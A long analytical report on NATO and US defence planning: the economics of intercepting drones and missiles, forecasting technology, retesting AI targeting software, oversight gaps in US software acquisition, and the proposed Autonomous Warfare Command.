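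The missile count is also doubtful. CSIS counts 74 cruise missiles launched that month, but the Ukrainian air force's list in Espreso's *Ukrainian forces down over 11,000 Russian air targets in October* (2025) has 96 of three common types shot down. Babaiev reports in *Russia's record missile blitz pounds Ukraine in October, surpassing 2023 levels* that AFP counted 270 missiles of all types, which would make the ratio about 20 to 1.

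Monthly totals don't show the nightly peaks, when Russia launched roughly 400 to 650 drones, according to Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 8 November 2025* (2025). Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X* estimates that about 40% of the month's drones were decoys. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,350* reports that Ukraine destroyed or neutralised 4,240 drones in the month, which is about 80% of those launched. ABC News found that Ukraine had stopped almost 87% the month before.

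The prices, probabilities and dates from here on are assumed. A NATO planner can choose between two ways to stop a drone. A guided missile costs €500,000 and hits 90% of the time. A small interceptor drone costs €5,000 and hits half the time, so the defender sends four at each target, which gives about a 94% chance that at least one hits (1 − 0.5⁴).

Firing one guided missile at each of 5,300 drones would cost €2.65 billion a month. Sending four interceptor drones at each would take 21,200 of them and cost €106 million, 25 times less. The 222 Russian missiles require more capable interceptors in either case, and firing two at each missile, at €4 million per interceptor, would add about €1.8 billion. Stopping the drones would therefore account for about 6% of the total bill if the interceptor drones work, and about 60% if they don't.

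The planner is writing in 2027, and guided missiles take three years to arrive. Intelligence staff think that an attack on NATO is possible from 2030, with 5,300 drones in a month at first and 1,000 more in each later year. NATO wants enough in stock for one month. How many guided missiles it needs against drones depends on when the cheap interceptor will work:

| Cheap interceptor works from | Guided missiles needed until then | Cost of those missiles | Interceptor drones needed in the first year they work |
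|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 21,200 (€106 million) |
| 2031 | 5,300 | €2.65 billion | 25,200 (€126 million) |
| 2033 | 7,300 | €3.65 billion | 33,200 (€166 million) |
| 2035 | 9,300 | €4.65 billion | 41,200 (€206 million) |

A one-year delay in the cheap interceptor, from 2030 to 2031, raises the total cost by €2.65 billion. Expecting the interceptor too early is a more serious error than expecting it too late. If the planner expects it in 2031 and it arrives in 2033, NATO will be 2,000 guided missiles short in 2032. NATO will probably discover the delay in 2031, and missiles ordered then can't arrive before 2034. If the planner expects it in 2033 and it arrives in 2031, NATO will have 2,000 spare missiles worth €1 billion, which it can still use against cruise missiles.

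Planners can't decide from either assessment alone how many guided missiles to buy as insurance. An extra missile is useful only if the cheap interceptor is late and an attack comes in the meantime. If the scientists put the chance of a delay at 50% and the intelligence staff put the chance of an attack at 10%, the missile has a 4.5% chance of stopping a drone (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). It pays for itself only if the drone would have done more than about €11 million of damage. A hit on a large power station might do that much, but most hits wouldn't, and decoys do no damage. If the intelligence staff raise their estimate to 20%, the threshold falls to about €5.6 million. The calculation undervalues the missile because it leaves out deterrence, since a full stock may persuade an enemy not to attack.

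Countermeasures can change the answer again. If Russia makes its drones faster and the cheap interceptor then hits only 20% of the time, the defender needs 11 per target to keep the chance of a hit above 90%, or 58,300 interceptors for 5,300 drones. These would cost €292 million, still far less than guided missiles, but they also need crews. On a night with 600 drones, launches would rise from 2,400 to 6,600. With three people and six launches per crew, the defence would need 3,300 people instead of 1,200, all near the drones' routes. It would then be short of crews, and of a command system that sends each crew to the right place, rather than of interceptors. Software that let one crew control several interceptors at once would help more than a lower price.

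Several allies want to add Sky Fortress, Ukraine's network of cheap acoustic sensors, to their own air defences. The network has already worked in war, so its maturity is not in doubt, but its record in Ukraine doesn't show how long it would take to cover another country or what Russia would do to make its drones harder to hear.

### What NATO's forecasters expect from AI

NATO's Science and Technology Organization, a network of more than 5,000 scientists and engineers, regularly publishes reports on technology trends for the next 20 years. Its latest, for 2025 to 2045, named AI and quantum technologies as likely to have the greatest effect on future security, according to *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (2026). Allied Command Transformation studies politics, resources and climate as well as technology. Its 2023 *Strategic Foresight Analysis*, which looks ahead to 2043, treats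 the rise of AI as one of several forces that will change the world in which NATO operates.

NATO also keeps a list of nine emerging and disruptive technologies: AI, autonomous systems, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, space, hypersonic systems, new materials and manufacturing, energy and propulsion, and next-generation communications networks. The list helps NATO organise research and write policy, but it is too broad to be a good guide to threats, since almost any new weapon fits somewhere on it. It can also draw attention away from weapons that are cheap rather than advanced, such as the Shahed, a slow propeller aircraft that is dangerous mainly because Russia can launch thousands of them.

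Published expectations for AI in command are hopeful and general. NATO expects AI and data analysis in its cloud programme to help commanders use data "faster and better". Petras describes a similar aim in NATO's 2023 concept for multi-domain operations, which coordinate action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Command is supposed to become a network that combines AI, shared data and human judgement. None of these expectations comes with a date or a measure. A checkable forecast would be more like "by the end of 2029, half of NATO's corps headquarters will receive usable target reports from another ally's sensors within five minutes".

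In its 2020 trend report, NATO's Science and Technology Organization expected data, AI, autonomy, space and hypersonic weapons to disrupt military capabilities within five to ten years, if they weren't doing so already. It expected quantum technologies, biotechnology and new materials to take 10 to 20 years. The forecast for AI and autonomy can already be checked, at least roughly, and it was right. NATO bought Maven in 2025, and CSIS estimates that drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. But the forecast would have been wrong only if almost nothing had happened by 2030, so it deserves limited credit. The forecast for quantum technologies can't be checked before the 2030s.

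Allied Command Transformation did a little better in its 2017 foresight study, which identified the trend of commercial companies dominating technological development. NATO has since bought its main AI system from Palantir, and Ukraine's forces communicate through SpaceX's satellites. This trend was less obvious in 2017 than the importance of AI was in 2020, and an alliance that took it seriously would have started working out earlier how to deal with such suppliers. NATO officials still complain about cloud services and rules for commercial data, which suggests that the allies did not act fast enough to turn the study's foresight into requirements with dates, which planners need if they are to use it.

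### AI as a planning tool

There is much less public evidence of AI in defence planning than in targeting. The clearest case is horizon scanning, the search for early signs of important change. For its 2023 trend report, the Science and Technology Organization used STEAM, a tool that applies machine learning to research publications to show which subjects are growing and who works on them. In 2025 NATO began introducing an AI tool for monitoring the information environment. This tool could help analysts judge an opponent's intent, but NATO doesn't say that defence planners use it.

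Scanning publications works best for technologies that begin in laboratories. It would have been a poor way to detect the Gerbera, a simple decoy drone that Russia uses to exhaust Ukraine's defences, because developers don't need to publish papers about a cheap airframe. Reports from Ukrainian units are a better source for changes of this kind. Scanning publications also misses secret work, and a country that stops publishing on a subject may look as if it has lost interest.

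NATO staffs have long worked out force requirements with JDARTS, a set of analysis tools that breaks a scenario into tasks and calculates the number of forces each task needs. NATO appears not to have published evidence that AI does any of this work. AI is also not always necessary, since a spreadsheet could repeat the drone calculation above for every plausible price and date in seconds.

AI could help more with slow simulations of combat. A simulation with five uncertain inputs and ten possible values for each has 100,000 combinations. If each run takes an hour, one computer would need more than 11 years to run them all. Analysts could run 2,000 combinations, which would take about 12 weeks, and train a machine-learning model to predict the results of the rest. Planners could then quickly see which inputs matter most. Such a model is reliable only for cases close to those it was trained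 on. Its prediction for a drone faster than any in the 2,000 runs would be little more than a guess, but would look as precise as its other predictions.

Wargames are another way to compare old and new technology. In NATO's Digital Ocean wargame in June 2025, players tested uncrewed vessels against frigates, patrol aircraft and submarines, partly to inform the planning process. The result depends on what the organisers assume about each system, as in AI-assisted operational wargames, and the makers of new systems have less combat data to offer than the makers of frigates.

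### Where the judgement can go wrong

Mirror-imaging means assuming that an opponent thinks like one's own staff. A NATO air staff plans drone and missile strikes as parts of one operation, so its analysts may look for the same coordination in Russian attacks. CSIS found that monthly launches of Shaheds and cruise missiles were moderately correlated in 2024, but that by October 2025 the correlation among drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles was close to zero. It concluded that factory output now shapes the campaign more than military planning does.

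Monthly totals can't show how many weapons Russia launches on a single night. On 30 October it launched 705 drones and missiles together, and British intelligence is almost certain that it aims to saturate Ukraine's defences. Factories may determine how much Russia launches in a month, but officers still choose which weapons to combine on a given night. Planners need monthly figures to estimate the stockpile and nightly figures to estimate the largest attack. Lapsley and Vandier say that NATO doesn't try to copy or match the way Russia fights, but a staff can fight in its own way and still misread its opponent.

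Threat inflation is harder to rule out because officials who want larger budgets also describe the threat in public. In his September speech, Rutte said that Russia was expected to produce at least 1,500 tanks and 3,000 armoured vehicles that year. He acknowledged that Russia was using such equipment in Ukraine, but gave no figure for losses. If Russia produced 1,500 tanks and lost 1,200 (an assumed number), its tank fleet would have grown by only 300. Many of the tanks leaving its factories have also been refurbished older ones, which are in limited supply.

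The spending target raises a similar suspicion. Rutte said that the capability targets require about 3.5% of GDP, and that it was a "coincidence" that this would bring European spending level with American spending. Lapsley and Vandier had written three months before the summit that the targets would push most allies beyond 3%, so the figure had some basis in earlier planning. They also insist that "Russia is not ten feet tall" and that NATO's assumptions are realistic. They may well be right, but they helped to run the process, and the assumptions are secret. NATO could ease the doubt without helping Russia by publishing the assumptions behind its 2013 or 2017 targets, so that outsiders could compare them with what Russia turned out to have.

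When allies adopt each other's threat assessments, a threat they all miss is a greater concern than one they exaggerate. Finance ministries have good reason to question an exaggerated threat, but nobody has a comparable reason to look for a missing one.

 

The consensus-minus-one rule stops a single ally from avoiding its share, but it doesn't help detect a mistake that all 32 make. The allies exchange intelligence, read the same trend reports and often buy from the same companies. An AI tool trained on their past assessments would reproduce the same omissions. A better check would be a small team with access to the secret targets and its own sources, including Ukrainian officers. The team would devise an attack that NATO's plan doesn't cover, and planners would have to address it before ministers adopted the next targets.

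National industry has an interest in every target. Rutte called the targets a "shopping list" and told companies there was a "massive opportunity". Lapsley and Vandier write that NATO has in effect become a market creator. Clear demand helps, because companies won't build factories unless they expect orders. But an ally that can choose how to achieve an effect can choose the option its own factories make. NATO also has an interest, because its innovation accelerator, DIANA, supports new defence companies, and a separate fund of more than €1 billion, backed by 24 allies, invests in them. Neither industry nor NATO's innovation bodies should supply the only estimate of when a product will be ready. In the drone example, if a maker promised the cheap interceptor for 2030 instead of 2031, planners would cut €2.65 billion of missiles from the plan.

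Command systems may lose out to platforms in NATO's planning. Petras argues that the 2025 targets still seem to favour platforms and separate domains over shared data and command across domains. The secret targets may be better than he fears, since he worked only from unclassified sources and Rutte named command and control among the priorities. Petras also notes that NATO's planning vocabulary sorts capabilities by function, such as command, protection and supply, rather than by service, which weakens his claim that the framework itself is built around domains. But allies do have incentives to favour platforms. If the target is ten air-defence batteries, a minister can point to the contracts and jobs, and NATO can count the batteries at the next review. Exchanging data with 31 other countries brings few jobs, and an ally can report that it has bought the software long before anyone knows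 whether the connection works.

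## Buying and testing command software that changes faster than defence plans

A connection that works when an ally buys it may fail before the next NATO review, because suppliers replace command software many times within one defence plan. NATO's current capability targets date from June 2025, its planning cycle lasts four years, and its *Demand Signal*, a public guide to what the alliance needs from industry, covers the period to 2035. In its AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) requires suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, a condition that Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes as "a primary procurement criterion". If a supplier releases a model every three months, a force that adopts each one will use 16 in one planning cycle and about 40 by 2035.

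There are good reasons to hurry, since an older model may make more mistakes and an enemy has had longer to learn its weaknesses. But the memo also calls for monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects deploy, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Unless those reports also include test results, an office that tests a model for six weeks will look worse than one that tests it for six days.

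### What needs testing again

A new model can be more accurate overall but make more mistakes on important cases. Suppose the old vision model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and its replacement labels 930 correctly. For the 50 test images that show farm trucks carrying long loads at harvest time, the old model labels 45 correctly and the new one labels 30. A staff that compares only the totals will install the new model and then mistake more farm trucks for launchers. The staff needs to repeat the whole test for each version and compare the results by season, region and type of object.

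The data can also change while the model stays the same. If a headquarters switches from satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels to cheaper ones with 50-centimetre pixels, a six-metre truck shrinks from 20 pixels long to 12. Developers may never have trained the model on images in which trucks appear that small.

A change in the enemy's behaviour is the easiest to miss. In the orchard example, one truck in 20 belonged to a drone crew, which gave a probability of 89% once the camera and the direction finder had both flagged it. If most crews moved to vans and only one truck in 100 was theirs, the same two flags would give a probability of about 62% (odds of 1 to 99, multiplied by 8 and by 20). The software would still pass its old test, and the screen would show 89% until someone updated the assumed share of trucks that belong to drone crews.

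A test result applies to one version of the software, used by particular people with particular data, in conditions like those of the test. For example, reviewers who have learned that the old model fails at dusk will, after an update, check the new model's dusk labels and trust its noon labels, even if its weakness is glare.

A force can retest a vision model quickly once it has built a set of test cases. If a model makes no errors in 300 cases, a staff can be about 95% confident that its error rate in such conditions is below 1%. With 300 cases for each of 20 combinations of season and region, the set has 6,000 cases. If analysts need ten minutes to establish the right answer for each case, they will spend 1,000 hours on the set, but a computer can then test each new version in an afternoon. The force has to add new cases as the enemy changes and keep the set secret from suppliers, who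 could otherwise train their models on it. Testing reviewers together with the software takes longer, because people have to take part.

### The US software pathway

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, June 2026) examined how far US purchasing rules make programme offices plan for such work. The Pentagon directs its software programmes to use the Software Acquisition Pathway, which it created in 2020 to replace slow, hardware-style purchasing with frequent releases. The pathway has a planning phase, in which an office writes its strategies for buying, testing, protecting and supporting the software, and an execution phase, in which it builds and releases the software in short cycles.

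Lugo and Davis took two hypothetical programmes through the planning phase. One is a targeting system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals, then recommends targets to a person. It has to run near the front, where connections are poor. The other is a flight planner that uses fixed rules to calculate fuel-saving routes. Because both follow the same pathway, a gap that appears only with the targeting system should come from the AI and not from vague rules in general.

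They then checked the rules against five concerns. Guidance counted as Explicit if it gave a direct duty, role, trigger or content requirement, Partial if it was relevant but too vague for offices to apply consistently, and Absent if the rules contained nothing meaningful on the concern.

| Concern | Result for the targeting system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No required content on the origin of training data, the quality of labels or dataset versions |
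| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific guidance sits outside the core instructions, so an office may miss it |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Support after delivery | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or decision gate |

The rules were generally adequate for the flight planner on all five counts. An officer can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather figures, but someone supervising a targeting model has to recognise when it is being used outside the conditions it was built for.

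The Pentagon has plenty of guidance on human oversight, including who is accountable and how an operator can override a system. But the pathway doesn't require an office to document how it applies this guidance to its own system, or an official to check the result. A targeting programme can therefore enter the execution phase without showing that its operators could stop the system. Testing is better covered because the pathway already requires a Test Strategy, to which an office can add the AI guidance. Lugo and Davis also warn of "procedural flattening", in which an office handles a new model as an ordinary software update and skips tests the model needs. Directive 3000.09's rule on reviewing changed algorithms doesn't cover decision support.

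Only one of the study's two authors, the one with experience of defence purchasing, did the coding, so nobody knows whether a second analyst would have agreed. The "partial" category covers everything from nearly adequate to nearly useless. The programmes were invented, and a careful office may already do all of this without a rule. The finding about the missing gate is the most reliable because anyone can check it by reading the instruction.

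The documents in the study date from November 2025 or earlier, and the rules have since changed. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes an instruction in force since 8 September. Pentagon organisations must now verify an AI system's performance benchmarks before deploying it and monitor them while it is in use, which partly fills the gap in support after delivery. The instruction also requires a person to approve safety-critical changes, but only to code that AI has written, not to targets that AI has recommended, so the gap in human oversight appears to remain.

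### What an oversight plan would contain

Lugo and Davis propose a branch of the pathway for AI, with required content on oversight, but leave the details open. A plan is useful only if its entries are specific enough for a system to fail them. For a targeting system, they might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Trucks and launchers in two named regions, from April to October |
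| Responsibility | The brigade commander approves strikes, and a named officer owns each data set and threshold |
| Information on the screen | The age and source of every image, and the nearest protected site |
| Pace | No more than six targets per reviewer per hour |
| Power to refuse | A reviewer can reject a target or demand a new image without a superior's permission |
| Proof that reviewers catch errors | They find at least 80% of deliberately seeded errors in a rehearsal with the current version |
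| Triggers for retesting | A new model, feed or region, or 18 rejected labels in any batch of 100 |
| Fallback | Staff can restore the last approved version within an hour |

The figure of 18 is based on reviewers normally rejecting about ten labels in 100. At that rate, chance alone would produce 18 or more rejections in only about one batch in 100, so a count that high is a reasonable sign that the model or the enemy has changed. However, reviewers who trust the software too much won't reject more labels as it gets worse, so the plan also needs the seeded errors.

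An official from outside the programme should check the plan before the execution phase and again after any trigger. This would delay some updates, but if the trigger was a new model, staff could keep using the last approved version in the meantime. New behaviour by the enemy would make the old version suspect too, so reviewers would have to slow down until the tests were finished. Programme offices can put much of this in their contracts. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office already supports terms on rollback and on the standards a new version must meet.

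### What faster buying gives up

NATO bought Maven in six months by skipping a competition. Rival bids would have shown what else was available and at what price, and a trial on the same data could have shown which product made fewer mistakes. NATO then took about 15 more months to certify the finished software. According to NCIA, SHAPE also plans to bring in new AI models through Maven, so the original purchase could give NATO access to models that did not exist when it signed the contract.

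NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which the allies' leaders endorsed in The Hague, extends this urgency to new technology in general. Allies should normally take no more than 24 months from identifying a need to bringing a new product into their forces. Market research should take about three months and testing and integration about 12, which leaves about nine for everything else, including the contract. Maven took about 21 months from identifying the requirement to certification, so the goal is realistic for software that already exists. To move faster, allies accept "some acquisition and procedural risks", though the plan still binds them to international law and NATO's principles of responsible use.

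The plan weakens each buyer's own comparison of products more than any other check. Allies can jointly buy a product that one member's innovation agency has already selected by competition, without holding another competition. According to NATO, the alliance's innovation accelerator, DIANA, has a similar service that lets allies buy a product after a successful prototype without a new competition. This saves small countries months of repeated work. But a drone detector that did well over Latvian forest may do badly on the Italian coast, and the second buyer has less reason to test for this.

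NATO's answer is an "innovation badge" for products that pass tests at one of six ranges. UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter-drone marketplace* reports that a NATO official described the badge to journalists as an assurance from a trusted party, not a certification. The badge covers only the configuration that NATO tested, and significant changes need a new test. That is the right principle, but at the time allies were still negotiating which changes count as significant. If every quarterly update did, the ranges would soon be full. The Latvian range, the busiest, planned five campaigns in 2026 and hosted 17 companies at the first. At that rate it could test 85 products a year, or about 21 if each had to be tested every quarter.

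The official said that working with industry was easy compared with changing NATO's own habits, including its defence planning. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO tried to connect industry with that planning by publishing a list of priorities for innovators drawn from it. The list covers large land formations, air and missile defence, deep strike, medical evacuation and logistics, but not command software, which all five depend on. Allies also agreed to link experiments to contract routes identified in advance, so that a product that does well has a buyer. But organisers may be reluctant to fail a product when a contract is waiting.

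Buying from several suppliers, as NSPM-11 requires, gives armed forces bargaining power and a replacement if one company leaves, but it makes thorough testing harder. With one vision model and one language model, each updated four times a year, a staff has eight new combinations to test annually. With three of each, there are 24 updates a year, and each changes three combinations, for a total of 72. The same number of testers will test each combination less well. Two suppliers for each job may be a better compromise than three.

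Common interfaces make it possible to swap a component without rebuilding the system. According to Forecast International, the Pentagon called in a January memo for interfaces and documentation good enough to do this "without prime contractor support". The force then no longer has one company responsible for the whole system, so it has to test the whole system itself. An interface checks a message's format but not its meaning. Suppose a commander accepts a model's labels when their confidence is 85% or higher. At a score of 85%, the old model was right 85% of the time, but its replacement is right only 70% of the time. Every message will still arrive in the correct format, but wrong labels at that score will double from 15 in 100 to 30.

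Exercises test the software, the users and the connections together, which no set of test images can do. JATEC's *Beacon Projects Help NATO Move Faster From Innovation to Operational Impact*, from a joint NATO–Ukraine training centre, describes projects that try out promising tools at scale and in realistic conditions before allies decide whether to buy them. Exercises are weak as independent tests, because the people running them want them to succeed and the developers who help the users may fix faults before anyone records them. They are also too rare. A force that received a new model every month and held three large exercises a year would use at least nine of the twelve versions without having tested them in a large exercise.

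A sensible approach would be to run every version through a secret automated test and save exercises for new models and other large changes. Evaluators who don't report to the programme should record the errors. How a force bought the software then matters less, because the force will notice when a product gets worse and can return to the previous version.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Another response to complexity is to reorganise the people who buy and use technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that spreading AI more widely through the US military, especially into physical systems such as drones, could be harder than using it in intelligence and decision support, as the military does now. On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters.

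Hegseth wants to combine purchasing with operations and move money and decisions closer to front-line units, so that soldiers, engineers and companies can adapt equipment quickly (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The new Autonomous Warfare Command would have "service-like authorities". In the US system, the services normally buy equipment and train people, while combatant commands run operations. The nearest precedent is US Special Operations Command, which has had its own budget and purchasing powers since the late 1980s.

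A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. In a memo of 30 November, its leaders set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for an initial capability, Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They plan to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December and to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation, but they wrote that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Myers reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026) that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass.

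The Senate Armed Services Committee considered creating a new service for unmanned and autonomous systems or leaving them to existing organisations, then proposed a four-star command. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that the idea drew partly on Replicator, a Pentagon effort to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems in under two years. An official who briefed reporters said the question was how to get such systems to commanders coherently, which buying more of them doesn't settle.

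In Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities argues that the Senate's version would add to the duplication, because the command's administration would repeat functions that exist elsewhere. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, which publishes the magazine, objects to building a command around a class of tools, since many small robots will become part of a soldier's personal equipment. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general whose institute receives money from weapons contractors, fears that central control would make drones less responsive to the commanders who need them. They made these arguments before Hegseth's announcement, which partly answers Deptula by promising to move decisions towards the front but does not answer Kavanagh.

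The number of headquarters is already growing. Myers and Tucker reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that each service will set up its own component of the new command. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, announced an autonomous warfare command earlier in the year, according to the Department of War. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) suggested in May that Southern Command's version could be a test case for how a larger command would work with regional ones. CSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan* contains a warning from space policy. It criticises the Pentagon for creating the Space Force and US Space Command almost together in 2019, because this gave a service chief and a four-star commander the same mission.

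If seven offices buy or direct drones and each has to coordinate with all the others, there are 21 links between them. Adding a new command would raise that to 28 if the offices carry on as before, or cut it to seven if they deal only with the new command. The command will therefore reduce duplication only if other offices give up money or authority, and none of the milestones Vincent lists involves closing an existing office.

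The approved mission concerns building and sustaining uncrewed systems, not the software that directs them. If the command writes its own control software, US forces will have one more system to connect to Maven and the services' networks. It could do more good by buying only drones that work with a shared control interface, a condition that a single large buyer is well placed to insist on.
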